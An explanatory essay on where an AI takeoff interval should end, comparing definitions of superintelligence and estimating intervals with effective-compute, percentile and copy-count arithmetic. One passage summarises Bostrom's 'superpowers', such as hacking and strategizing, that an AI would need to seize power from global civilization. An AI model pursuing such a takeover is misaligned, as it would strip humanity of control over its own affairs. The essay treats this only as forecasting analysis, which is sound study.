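# Where a takeoff interval ends: the choice of a superintelligence endpoint

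## What is a takeoff interval, and where can it end?

In the literature on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI is about as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The takeoff interval is the time this transition takes, and debates about whether takeoff will be fast or slow are mostly about how long the interval is.

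The length of a takeoff interval matters because it is the time people have to react. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Over decades, people could negotiate treaties and train new experts, but in a few hours they could do little more than carry out existing plans.

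Neither end of the interval is sharply defined. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) to superintelligence as the classic definition of takeoff speed, then calls both terms "very slippery". According to the post, people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder kind of system in mind and so expect a longer takeoff after it. Two forecasters could expect the same systems on the same dates and still give intervals that differ by two years, if one starts the interval at a competent office assistant and the other at a system, arriving two years later, that can do any desk job.

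The same thing can happen at the end of the interval. To make that easier to see, we keep the start fixed from here on, at AI that is about as good as the median person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the term AGI in the same way. This starting point is partly a convention, because AI's abilities are uneven, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the median across most tasks to be superhuman at many of them already. But an error in the start changes every interval by the same number of months, so it doesn't affect the difference between two intervals, though it does affect their ratio. If the start is set a year too early, intervals of one and three years become two and four, and "three times as long" becomes "twice as long".

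Some researchers avoid the word superintelligence. In its report on takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considers how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Planned Obsolescence suggests looking at physical technology instead, and measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year. These measures are reasonable and may be easier to observe, but they track something other than the arrival of superintelligence, for which forecasters still publish estimates.

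### The curve

The standard picture of the interval is a diagram in chapter 4 of Bostrom's book. It plots the intellectual capability of the most advanced AI system against time, with a curve that rises past four marks.

The lowest mark is the human baseline, the level of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country. Takeoff begins when the system reaches it. The next mark is the crossover, where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. The civilization baseline is higher still, at the point where one system matches humanity's combined intellectual capability. The last mark is strong superintelligence, which Bostrom describes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Takeoff is complete there, though the system may go on improving.

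Bostrom fixes the human and civilization baselines at 2014, the year his book was published. Without a fixed date, the baselines a system has to reach would rise as people got better tools.

*Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, lists the marks in the order given above and says the shape of the curve is probably an example, not a prediction. The vertical axis has no units, and although the diagram shows that the civilization baseline lies above the human baseline, the size of the gap does not show how much harder the civilization baseline is to reach or how much later it comes.

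### Why the crossover is no endpoint

Three of the four marks are levels of ability. The crossover is a change in who or what is doing the work, and this makes it a poor place to stop a clock. The reason is clearest in the small model that Bostrom uses:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is optimization power, meaning the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement: the higher it is, the less a given effort achieves. The effort has three sources, which are the system itself, the project that builds it, and the rest of the world:

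$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

The crossover is the point beyond which $O_{\text{system}}$ exceeds the sum of the other two, so its position depends on how much everybody else is doing. Suppose a system contributes as much to its own improvement as 500 good researchers would. It is past the crossover in a company where 200 people work on it and there is little relevant research elsewhere, but the same system is well short of the crossover in an industry where 5,000 researchers produce work that helps to improve it. Bostrom accordingly calls the crossover a variable level and says only that a system *may* pass it sometime during takeoff. If other AI systems did much of the outside work, the crossover could even come above the civilization baseline, contrary to the order in the diagram.

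*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary organisation is from this condition. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. If Google's products also drove its employees around, organised their thoughts and ran most of the rest of their day, a 10% improvement in everything might make them nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then be at the crossover. Reaching the crossover depends on the share of a project's inputs that consists of its own outputs and doesn't require a particular level of intelligence.

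In a note to the chapter, Bostrom allows that the crossover may be gradual, with the system outperforming the outside research team on one improvement task after another.

The crossover matters for the length of the interval because it can change the slope of the curve. In one of Bostrom's examples, the outside effort is a constant, $c$, and the system becomes easier to improve as it grows, with recalcitrance $R = 1/I$. Before the crossover, the system's own contribution is negligible, so $dI/dt = cI$, and he sets the constant so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's contribution equals the outside effort and the total has doubled. After that, $dI/dt = (c + I)I$, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. He offers these figures only as an illustration, and they depend on the assumed $R$. With constant recalcitrance and a system that does all the work itself,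 the same model gives exponential growth. In either case, the crossover helps explain how quickly the system reaches the higher marks, but it doesn't settle which of them should be called superintelligence.

### Several finishing lines with one name

Writers have used "superintelligence" for quite different points on the curve, and Bostrom himself has used it for more than one. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), which shares its title with the 2014 book, required a superintelligence to be general and far better than the best individual human brains at every kind of thinking that matters. The book's diagram doesn't mark the level of the best human brains, but they belong somewhere above the human baseline, which describes a representative adult, and below the civilization baseline, which adds everyone together. A system could meet the essay's definition and still have most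 of the book's takeoff ahead of it.

Recent definitions are no more uniform. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the 2009 essay's definition. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which ASI outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They also concede that a system that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no single person is an expert in everything.

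In rough order from least to most capable, these four endpoints are expert level nearly everywhere, much better than the best individuals, better than large expert groups, and vastly beyond all of humanity combined. "Three years from human-level AI to superintelligence" is a different forecast with each of them. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve may still give different intervals because they chose different endpoints. Two people who both say "three years" may also expect very different rates of progress, if one means a system that beats the best mathematicians and physicists at their own work and the other means a system that outdoes all of humanity combined.

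Most of this variety falls under three candidate endpoints. Under the best-human endpoint, the interval ends when AI exceeds the most capable individual humans, by a margin if the definition states one. Under the civilization endpoint, it ends when AI exceeds what very large groups of people, or all of humanity, can do together. Under the limits endpoint, it ends when AI comes close to the greatest capability that physics and mathematics allow.

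These endpoints only loosely match the marks on Bostrom's diagram. Strong superintelligence is best read as the civilization endpoint plus a large margin, whose size Bostrom leaves open ("vastly greater"). The diagram doesn't mark the limits endpoint, although he expects the growth in his models to break down as a system approaches the physical limits of information processing. Genewein and colleagues name a mathematical version of the limits endpoint, Universal AI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer can run and that ever stronger systems could only approximate.

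### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

Since the vertical axis has no units, we need another scale to measure the distance between two endpoints. A common one is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes it as the product $AC$, where $C$ is the computation used to train a model and $A$ is a multiplier for progress in algorithms. The distances can be enormous, so researchers count them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses this scale to estimate how much room for improvement physics leaves.

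Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips. A year later it has 4,000 of the same kind, and its engineers have found a training method that gets the same result with 40% of the computation. Each chip now does the work of 2.5 chips under the old method, so the 4,000 chips do the work of 10,000. Effective compute has grown tenfold, or one order of magnitude, while the number of chips has grown fourfold. A second year of the same growth would bring the total increase in effective compute to a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude.

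The rate in this example is close to what Genewein and colleagues estimate for the real world. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They stress that every factor is uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the factor for algorithms at 6, which would double the product to 22.5.

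The time needed to cover an order of magnitude depends on the growth rate. At ten times a year, three orders of magnitude take three years. At four times a year, roughly what better hardware and algorithms would deliver if spending stopped growing, they take about five. Neither rate would be a safe guide if AI systems took over much of the research.

The other caution is that effective compute measures what goes into a system, whereas the endpoints describe what it can do. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute might bring linear growth in new capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the link between compute and capability as an unspecified function $F$, from effective compute to the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and assumes only that $F$ is differentiable.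 Converting a distance in orders of magnitude of effective compute into a distance in ability therefore requires a further assumption about $F$, and the measurements that could support one come from systems whose abilities people can still test.

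## When has an AI passed the best human?

The best-human endpoint is the oldest of the three candidates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good, a statistician, used the definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

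A machine could start an intelligence explosion while falling far short of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It could be hopeless at poetry and diplomacy, as long as it beat every engineer at designing machines. Someone who ends the takeoff interval when the explosion becomes possible may therefore end it years before any machine meets Good's definition.

Good's definition specifies whom the machine must beat ("any man however clever"), by how much ("far"), and on what share of tasks ("all"). Later writers chose differently on each of these, and every change moves the endpoint.

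### The definitions side by side

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, still required a large margin over the best humans, but not in every field. He defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Social skills and wisdom count as fields, as does creativity in science. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he excludes them because, he says, they are not intellects and they perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

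In an *FAQ* posted to a mailing list in August 1998, Bostrom wrote instead that a superintelligence "greatly outperforms" the best human brains. The two wordings differ for a system that is fast but not clever. His paper considers a human-level AI whose hardware doubles in speed every 18 months. After 15 years and ten doublings, it would think about 1,000 times as fast as it did at the start and get through a 2,000-hour working year in two hours. It would outperform everyone at work with a deadline, but it still couldn't solve a problem that the original system couldn't have solved at any speed. Bostrom calls this weak superintelligence. In a 2005 postscript, he reserves "strong superintelligence" for minds that are functionally superior to ours as well as faster. The same phrase sets a far higher bar in his 2014 book.

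In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stipulates that speed and intelligence are independent, so speeding up an ordinary mind does not make it more intelligent. He then defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any amount. AI++, which he equates with superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

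AI+ and AI++ both compare an AI with the same person and differ only in how far the AI must surpass that person. Chalmers still needs one premise that AI will soon lead to AI+ and another that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. A reader can accept the first premise but doubt the second. Chalmers allows decades for each step, a deliberately cautious figure, and thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. An interval that ends at AI+ leaves out the second step.

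Chalmers acknowledges that all this assumes a single measure of intelligence that applies to any system, and that someone might deny there is one. The mouse comparison depends most on this assumption, because we would have to put mice and people on one scale, measure the distance between them, and mark off the same distance above the cleverest person. The comparison conveys the idea of something very far above us well, but nobody could use it to date an event.

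Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, does not require a superhuman system to beat the best human by any particular margin. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the paper sorts general AI into five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms 100% of skilled people. The comparison seems to be with individuals rather than with all skilled people working together, because METR's summary places the systems of the time below the *median* skilled person in most domains. On that reading, a system reaches the top level once it outperforms every skilled person individually.

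The AI Futures Project defines two milestones relative to the best humans. Its top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, must match or beat the leading experts on virtually every cognitive task. Its ASI must be "much better than the best humans", by a margin twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

| Milestone | People to beat | Margin | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
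| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | anyone, however clever | "far" | "all" |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | best human brains | "much" | "practically every field" |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | most intelligent human | none | one overall measure |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | most intelligent human | as large as the gap from mouse to human | one overall measure |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | top human experts | none; a tie is enough | "virtually all" |
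| ASI (AI Futures Project) | best humans | twice the gap from median professional to best human | "virtually all" |

### The best human at what?

"The best human" can mean one outstanding person or a different champion for each task. Chalmers compares AI with a single individual, the most intelligent human. Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" suggests a separate comparison with the leaders of each field.

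Surpassing the most brilliant individual and surpassing the best human at each task can be very different thresholds. On a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, the most brilliant person alive might be the best in the world at five and ordinary at the other 995, because nobody has time to master everything. An AI at the level of a good professional on every task would beat her on 99.5% of the list, so it would have surpassed her if "virtually all" tasks is enough. It still may not beat the champion at any task. A single overall score doesn't remove the problem, since someone has to decide how much her five best tasks count.

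The required share of tasks can matter just as much, because AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose AI passes the best human at 60 tasks out of 100 within a year of the start of the interval, at 95 within four years, and at the last one after fifteen. A forecaster who requires "most" tasks reports an interval of one year. "Virtually all", if it means 95%, gives four years. "All" gives fifteen, because the interval then lasts until AI passes the best human at the slowest task, however minor that task is.

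Official definitions do use "most", although for the lower milestone of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as METR quotes it, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights tasks by what people pay for them, but doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform. If it means the best humans in each occupation, an AI that met this definition could be more advanced than one that only just beat an average professional at virtually everything.

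There is also no agreed way to count tasks, so a threshold such as 95% has no definite meaning until someone specifies the list. Mathematics is one task on some lists and fifty on others. A system that excels at everything except mathematics could score 99% or 60%, depending on the list.

### Ninety-five per cent of remote jobs

The AI Futures Project uses jobs as its list. The notes to its model define a TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare. The project imagines the system "dropped into the present day", which keeps the list of jobs from changing as AI changes the economy. Bostrom's fixed date similarly keeps his baselines from changing.

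A TED-AI must also meet a limit on computing power. It doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, because there might not be enough computing power to run so many copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using no more than half of the computing power in the US that is suitable for AI. Without a limit of this kind, a system that needed a whole data centre to replace one accountant would qualify.

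A system could meet the 95% test while still being worse than people at the most difficult research. If 40 million Americans worked remotely, the exempt 5% would be two million jobs, many times the number of mathematicians and physicists in the country. It may be more likely that AI will surpass people at such research before it meets the test, given how much effort AI companies put into mathematics and programming.

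The headline definition requires the level of top experts, whereas the note requires only full automation, and an employer could reasonably call a job automated once a machine does it as well as the person it replaced. Read literally, the note describes AI that can replace ordinary professionals nearly everywhere, which is close to the start of the takeoff interval rather than its end. The headline is probably the better guide to what the project means, since TED-AI's full name refers to dominating top experts. The project also warns that its model translates skill in AI research into general ability only very roughly.

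For ASI, the note keeps the present day, the tech company's resources, the three months and the 95% of jobs, and it adds the margin over the best human. It doesn't repeat the limit on computing power.

The project also defines "the median professional" as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the standard American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the job. It does this because occupations differ in size and in how competent their members are, so the requirement for ASI would otherwise vary a good deal from one to another.

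Using the SAT group's median for every occupation prevents selective professions from having an easier target. Suppose people are scored by how good they would be at mathematics after training, with the SAT group's median at 0. Suppose also that the best mathematician scores 5 and the median working mathematician scores 2.5, because the profession admits few people and most of them are talented. An ASI must exceed the best score by twice the gap between the best and the median. It would need 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10 using the working median, but 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 using the SAT group's median. In an occupation with the same top score that takes almost anyone, the working median would be near 0, so an ASI would need about 15 with either method.

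### Twice the gap

Measuring "twice the gap" requires a unit, and the AI Futures Project uses the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a group spreads around its average. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one SD above average, about 2.3% are more than two, and about one in 740 is more than three.

The project sets out the procedure for an earlier milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, and refers back to it for ASI. First, take the relevant group of people and imagine drawing as many more of them as you like from the process that produced them, for instance from parallel Earths. Then find the AI's percentile $p$ in this endless population, and convert the percentile into SDs:

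$$s = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the function that gives the share of a normal distribution lying below a given number of SDs, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function in reverse. A system better than 97.7% of the population has $s = 2$. The ASI rule is then

$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The median person has $s = 0$ by construction, so the rule reduces to

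$$s_{\text{ASI}} = 3\,s_{\text{top}}$$

To get a number out of it, we have to say how exceptional the best human is. If we treat the best of 1,000 people as a one-in-1,000 talent, and do the same for larger groups, the results are these:

| Best human out of | $s_{\text{top}}$ | $s_{\text{ASI}}$ | How rare a person at the ASI's level would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
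| 1 million | 4.75 | 14.3 | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 100 million | 5.61 | 16.8 | 1 in 10⁶³ |

The best human rises by only 2.5 SDs between the first row and the last, but the rule triples that difference, so the ASI has to rise by about 7.6 SDs. The choice of human therefore also affects the size of the margin. Two forecasters may agree on "twice the gap" but have very different systems in mind if one is thinking of the best researcher in a company and the other of the best in a generation.

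The ASI threshold also depends on luck. The best person in a group of 1,000 won't be exactly a one-in-1,000 talent, and in more than a quarter of such groups, the best will be a one-in-3,000 talent or rarer. That person has an $s$ of at least 3.40, which raises the ASI threshold from 9.3 to 10.2 or higher. Two companies with equally good hiring could therefore have thresholds a full SD apart because one happened to employ someone exceptionally talented.

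### Does a bell curve mean anything at 9.3?

About 100 billion (10¹¹) people have ever lived, so we would expect a one-in-10²⁰ person only once in a billion human histories. We would need about 10¹⁷ parallel Earths, each with its own version of a 1,000-person AI company, to expect one such researcher on the company's research staff.

The project's note introduces the bell curve as part of a definition and doesn't argue that research ability follows one, so the rule shouldn't be read as a prediction that this person would turn up. Within the human range this is harmless, because the conversion only relabels ranks. "Better than 97.7% of people" and "two SDs above the median" mean the same thing. The rule uses the curve because doubling a gap requires distances, which ranks alone don't provide. It uses the parallel Earths because any AI that beats everyone alive would otherwise be at the hundredth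 percentile.

The number of SDs a person is above average can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from a rank or a measurement. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 272 cm. Average male height is about 175 cm with an SD of about 7 cm, so he was nearly 14 SDs above average. His rank as the tallest of several billion men converts to only about 6 SDs. Both figures are correct, but they differ because real heights stop following a bell curve at the extremes. Wadlow had a disorder that produced too much growth hormone. We can see where the curve fails for height because height has a natural unit, but research ability has none, and there is no person at 9.3 SDs to check against.

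The rule also measures an AI's progress only on tasks between two extremes of difficulty. No human brain could multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in a second, so drawing people from more Earths wouldn't help. A laptop can, so its percentile is exactly 100, its $s$ is infinite, and the rule already places it past ASI on that task, along with every faster machine. At the other extreme, many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI can surpass them, let alone by twice the gap. The qualifier "virtually all" has to allow for every task with a ceiling this low.

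Definitions without a margin avoid most of this problem. Deciding whether a system is AI+ or a TED-AI only requires ranking it against certain people, to see whether it is better than them or at least as good. A definition needs a scale only if it uses words such as "far", "much" or "twice".

An ability 9.3 SDs above the median is easier to picture as a multiple of the median person's ability than as a rarity of one person in 10²⁰. The model that uses these definitions includes such a multiple for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and taste grows roughly exponentially with SDs. Tripling the SDs therefore cubes the ratio, so a superintelligent AI researcher would have about 51 times the median researcher's taste, or about 14 times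 the top researcher's.

But cubing also magnifies any error in the ratio. If the top researcher is twice as good as the median, the AI researcher has to be only 8 times as good as the median, but if the top researcher is ten times as good, the AI has to be 1,000 times as good. The evidence for exponential growth is also thin. It includes a survey of twelve people, whose answers suggest that an SD near the top of the human range is worth about as much as one lower down. This gives some support for the curve up to about 3 SDs, but the survey doesn't cover the next six, and in the model itself growth flattens as research taste approaches an upper limit.

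Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a similar assumption when comparing two ways to extrapolate ability beyond the human range. In one, each order of magnitude of effective compute improves an AI's rank among people by a factor of 20, for example from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000. In the other, each order of magnitude adds about 1.2 SDs within a profession, assuming ability there follows a bell curve. The essay argues for using SDs because improvement by rank seems too slow near and beyond the top of the human range, but it describes the 1.2 as a guess with "huge error bars".

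A gain of 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude of effective compute is similar at first to a gain of a factor of 20 in rank. Going from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000 is a gain of 0.8 SDs, not far from 1.2. The next factor of 20 gains less than 0.7, and the gains keep shrinking because each further SD on a bell curve is much rarer than the one before. The best of 1,000 people and the AI Futures Project's ASI are 6.2 SDs apart. Covering that distance takes about five orders of magnitude of effective compute at 1.2 SDs each, but about thirteen if each gains only a factor of 20 in rank.

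The choice of human also matters on this scale. If the best human is the best of 100 million, the margin is 11.2 SDs, which takes more than nine orders of magnitude even at the faster rate of 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude. The essay's example covers six orders of magnitude. It starts slightly below the best human researchers, adds 7.2 SDs, and ends about 6 SDs above the human range. That system would roughly qualify as ASI against the best of 1,000 people, but it would have only a little over half the margin required against the best of 100 million.

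## When has an AI passed all of humanity combined?

An AI could beat every living person at every task and still lose to a group of them. A company with thousands of engineers can design a modern airliner in ten years, which no single engineer could do. The civilization endpoint compares AI with people working together, so where it falls depends on how many people there are, how well they cooperate and what tools they have.

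Bostrom's civilization baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and strong superintelligence lies far above it. "Combined" can mean two things, which Bostrom's diagram doesn't distinguish. All of humanity might work together on one problem, such as developing a vaccine, and an AI system would have to match the result. Or people might go on working on millions of different problems, as they do now, and the system would have to match all of that work at once. Meeting the second standard depends much more on how much hardware the system has. A system that could equal humanity at any one problem, but could handle only a thousand problems at a time, would meet the first standard and miss the second.

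He makes a similar comparison when he asks what an AI would need to seize power. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of chapter summaries as *Superintelligence 6*, lists six "superpowers", including hacking, strategizing and technology research. An ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The civilization baseline stays fixed at 2014, but an AI trying to seize power has to deal with its actual opponents. If it hacks better than all the security experts of 2014 combined, but the defenders of its own day have equally good AI, it has passed the baseline in hacking without gaining the superpower.

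### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, another summary in the series, describes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. It only has to be at least as fast as a typical human mind, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry based on Bostrom's book.

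The three forms of superintelligence have different thresholds, and only the collective form comes close to the civilization endpoint by definition. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a collective superintelligence has to perform far better than "any current cognitive system", including companies and the scientific community, across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that a large company doesn't qualify because, although corporations are strong examples of collective intelligence, Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any human group today. A speed superintelligence has to be much faster than one person, so a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as ours would qualify even if a large university got through more work.

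Each form also suits different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, because each has to do the whole search and the group gains only from having a quick or lucky member.

Bostrom defines a system's direct reach as the tasks it can do itself. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first creating other systems. He argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually lead to the others. Direct reach is the better guide to when takeoff ends, because counting indirect reach would mean that humanity has been superintelligent all along, assuming people are able to build a superintelligence.

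### Thirty thousand experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues compare AI with a much smaller group than Bostrom does, but describe that group in more detail. Their ASI must, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Such a group is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also be at least about ten times as fast. It has to beat such groups at virtually all tasks, so a program that is superhuman only at Go or predicting protein shapes doesn't qualify.

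The group is idealised, because real research fields duplicate work and quarrel over funding. A footnote raises the bar further by requiring the system to beat the best result that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether as a group of the ideal size or as one individual. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. On a task like that, an AI has to beat Kasparov. A system that meets this definition has therefore also passed the best human at virtually every task, though the definition doesn't require any particular margin.

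The numbers are illustrative. Genewein and colleagues introduce them to give their definition "a bit more flavor", and in their summary they mention only thousands of experts working for years.

### Why the experts have 2010 technology

The 2010 date, like the 2014 date of Bostrom's baselines, keeps the target from rising as people get better tools. Without a fixed date, AI would raise the target especially fast. Suppose a new AI system can do as much as 30,000 experts working without it, and the experts then become three times as productive by using it. If the endpoint depends on what experts can currently do, the system is now well short of it, although the system hasn't changed. A better system might make the experts more productive and move the endpoint again.

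Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then using it. If that counted, nothing could ever be superintelligent. Fixing the technology at 2010 levels prevents this. Genewein and colleagues say only that the group couldn't build an ASI first, so the experts may presumably invent other tools during their ten years. The assumption that they couldn't build an ASI seems reasonable, since the semiconductor industry alone employs far more than 30,000 people.

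The fixed date has a drawback, however, because the AI can use everything that people have learned since 2010 and the experts can't. A student today can train a program to recognise objects in photographs in an afternoon, using methods and chips that the experts of 2010 would have needed years to develop, but that doesn't make the student's mind superhuman. An AI has the same advantage, which grows every year, so part of its lead over the experts would come from their being out of date.

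### When people have nothing to add

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition under which a system would count as superintelligent once it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". This definition needs no fixed date because the people in the comparison always have the system itself to work with, so they are never out of date.

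This bar is higher, perhaps much higher. On some scale of general ability, the 2010 experts might score 10, the system 50, and people working with the system 60. The system would far outscore the experts, but people would still improve its score by a fifth, so it wouldn't yet be superintelligent. Its successor might not be either, because people might improve that system's score too.

Genewein and colleagues keep their first definition. They object to the height of the bar, and also argue that the idea of obsolescence leads readers to overlook the role people would still have. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a powerful ASI, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. A system might design houses better than any architect, but a family would still have to say what kind of home it wanted.

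### Counting copies

If 30,000 experts work for ten years, they do 300,000 expert-years of work. To do that work in a tenth of the time, an AI has to do 300,000 expert-years of work in one year. One way is to run 300,000 copies of a system that is only as good as one expert and works at human speed.

How long would it take to have that many copies? If $N_0$ copies run at the start of the interval, and their number grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time to reach $N$ copies is

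$$t = \frac{\log(N/N_0)}{\log g}$$

This calculation assumes for now that a human-level copy is worth one expert, and that all growth in effective compute goes into running more copies. Starting from one copy and growing tenfold a year, it takes about 5.5 years to reach 300,000 copies and about 10 to reach eight billion, or roughly one for every person alive.

A single copy is an artificially low starting point. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI companies could run hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers, "if not initially, then after a few years". Starting with a million copies, reaching eight billion takes about 4 years, but the starting number is already more than three times the 300,000 needed. If headcount were all that mattered, the AI would become superintelligent on the day it reached human level, and the takeoff interval would be zero.

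The growth rate matters too. If spending didn't grow, effective compute might grow only fourfold a year. At the high end, Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) that the number of AI copies could grow 25-fold a year.

| Growth per year | From 1 copy to 300,000 | From 1 copy to 8 billion | From 1 million copies to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9.1 years | 16.4 years | 6.5 years |
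| 10-fold | 5.5 years | 9.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 25-fold | 3.9 years | 7.1 years | 2.8 years |

At tenfold annual growth, a tenfold error in another assumption changes the answer by only one year. If it takes ten median-level copies to replace one expert, the AI needs one more year. If half the compute goes into training and experiments, it needs about four more months. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced AI might also require much more compute, but they don't say how much. If newer systems take a hundred times as much compute to run, the AI needs two more years. Strong superintelligence would add three years to the time for eight billion copies, if "vastly greater" means a thousand times humanity's combined capability.

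An AI could therefore meet a headcount version of the civilization endpoint even if no copy outperformed an ordinary professional. The civilization endpoint would then come before the best-human endpoint, although it sounds more demanding.

### The case that scale is enough

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones did. They find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be the step from AGI to ASI. On this view, the main question is whether computing power can keep growing for long enough.

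Their argument starts from human organisations, which solve problems that no individual can. A group of AIs could divide up its work in the same way and would have some advantages over a human organisation. A company can start more copies within hours, whereas training more human researchers takes years. Each copy can share what it learns with all the others. People can talk to only a few colleagues at a time, so large organisations need layers of managers, but an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

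Scale might also make up for research getting harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. At tenfold annual growth, the number of artificial researchers would increase 18-fold in about 15 months. At fourfold annual growth, with no increase in spending, it would take about two years.

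But Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which kinds of problems large groups of AIs could solve, or how fast a group's ability would grow with its size, and they don't claim to have shown that scale is enough.

### Do ten times as many copies do ten times as much?

The calculation above assumes that they do, but large groups lose time to meetings, misunderstandings and duplicated work. Suppose that a group's output per year is proportional to $N^\lambda$, where $N$ is its size and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\lambda = 1$, a group ten times as large does ten times as much. When $\lambda = 0$, extra members add nothing. To work ten times as fast as 30,000 experts, an AI at human speed then needs

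$$N = 30{,}000 \times 10^{1/\lambda}$$

copies, assuming that copies coordinate as well as experts do.

| $\lambda$ | Effect of a group ten times as large | Copies needed | Time from one copy at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the output | 300,000 | 5.5 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3 million | 6.5 years |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 300 million | 8.5 years |
| 0 | none | no number is enough | never |

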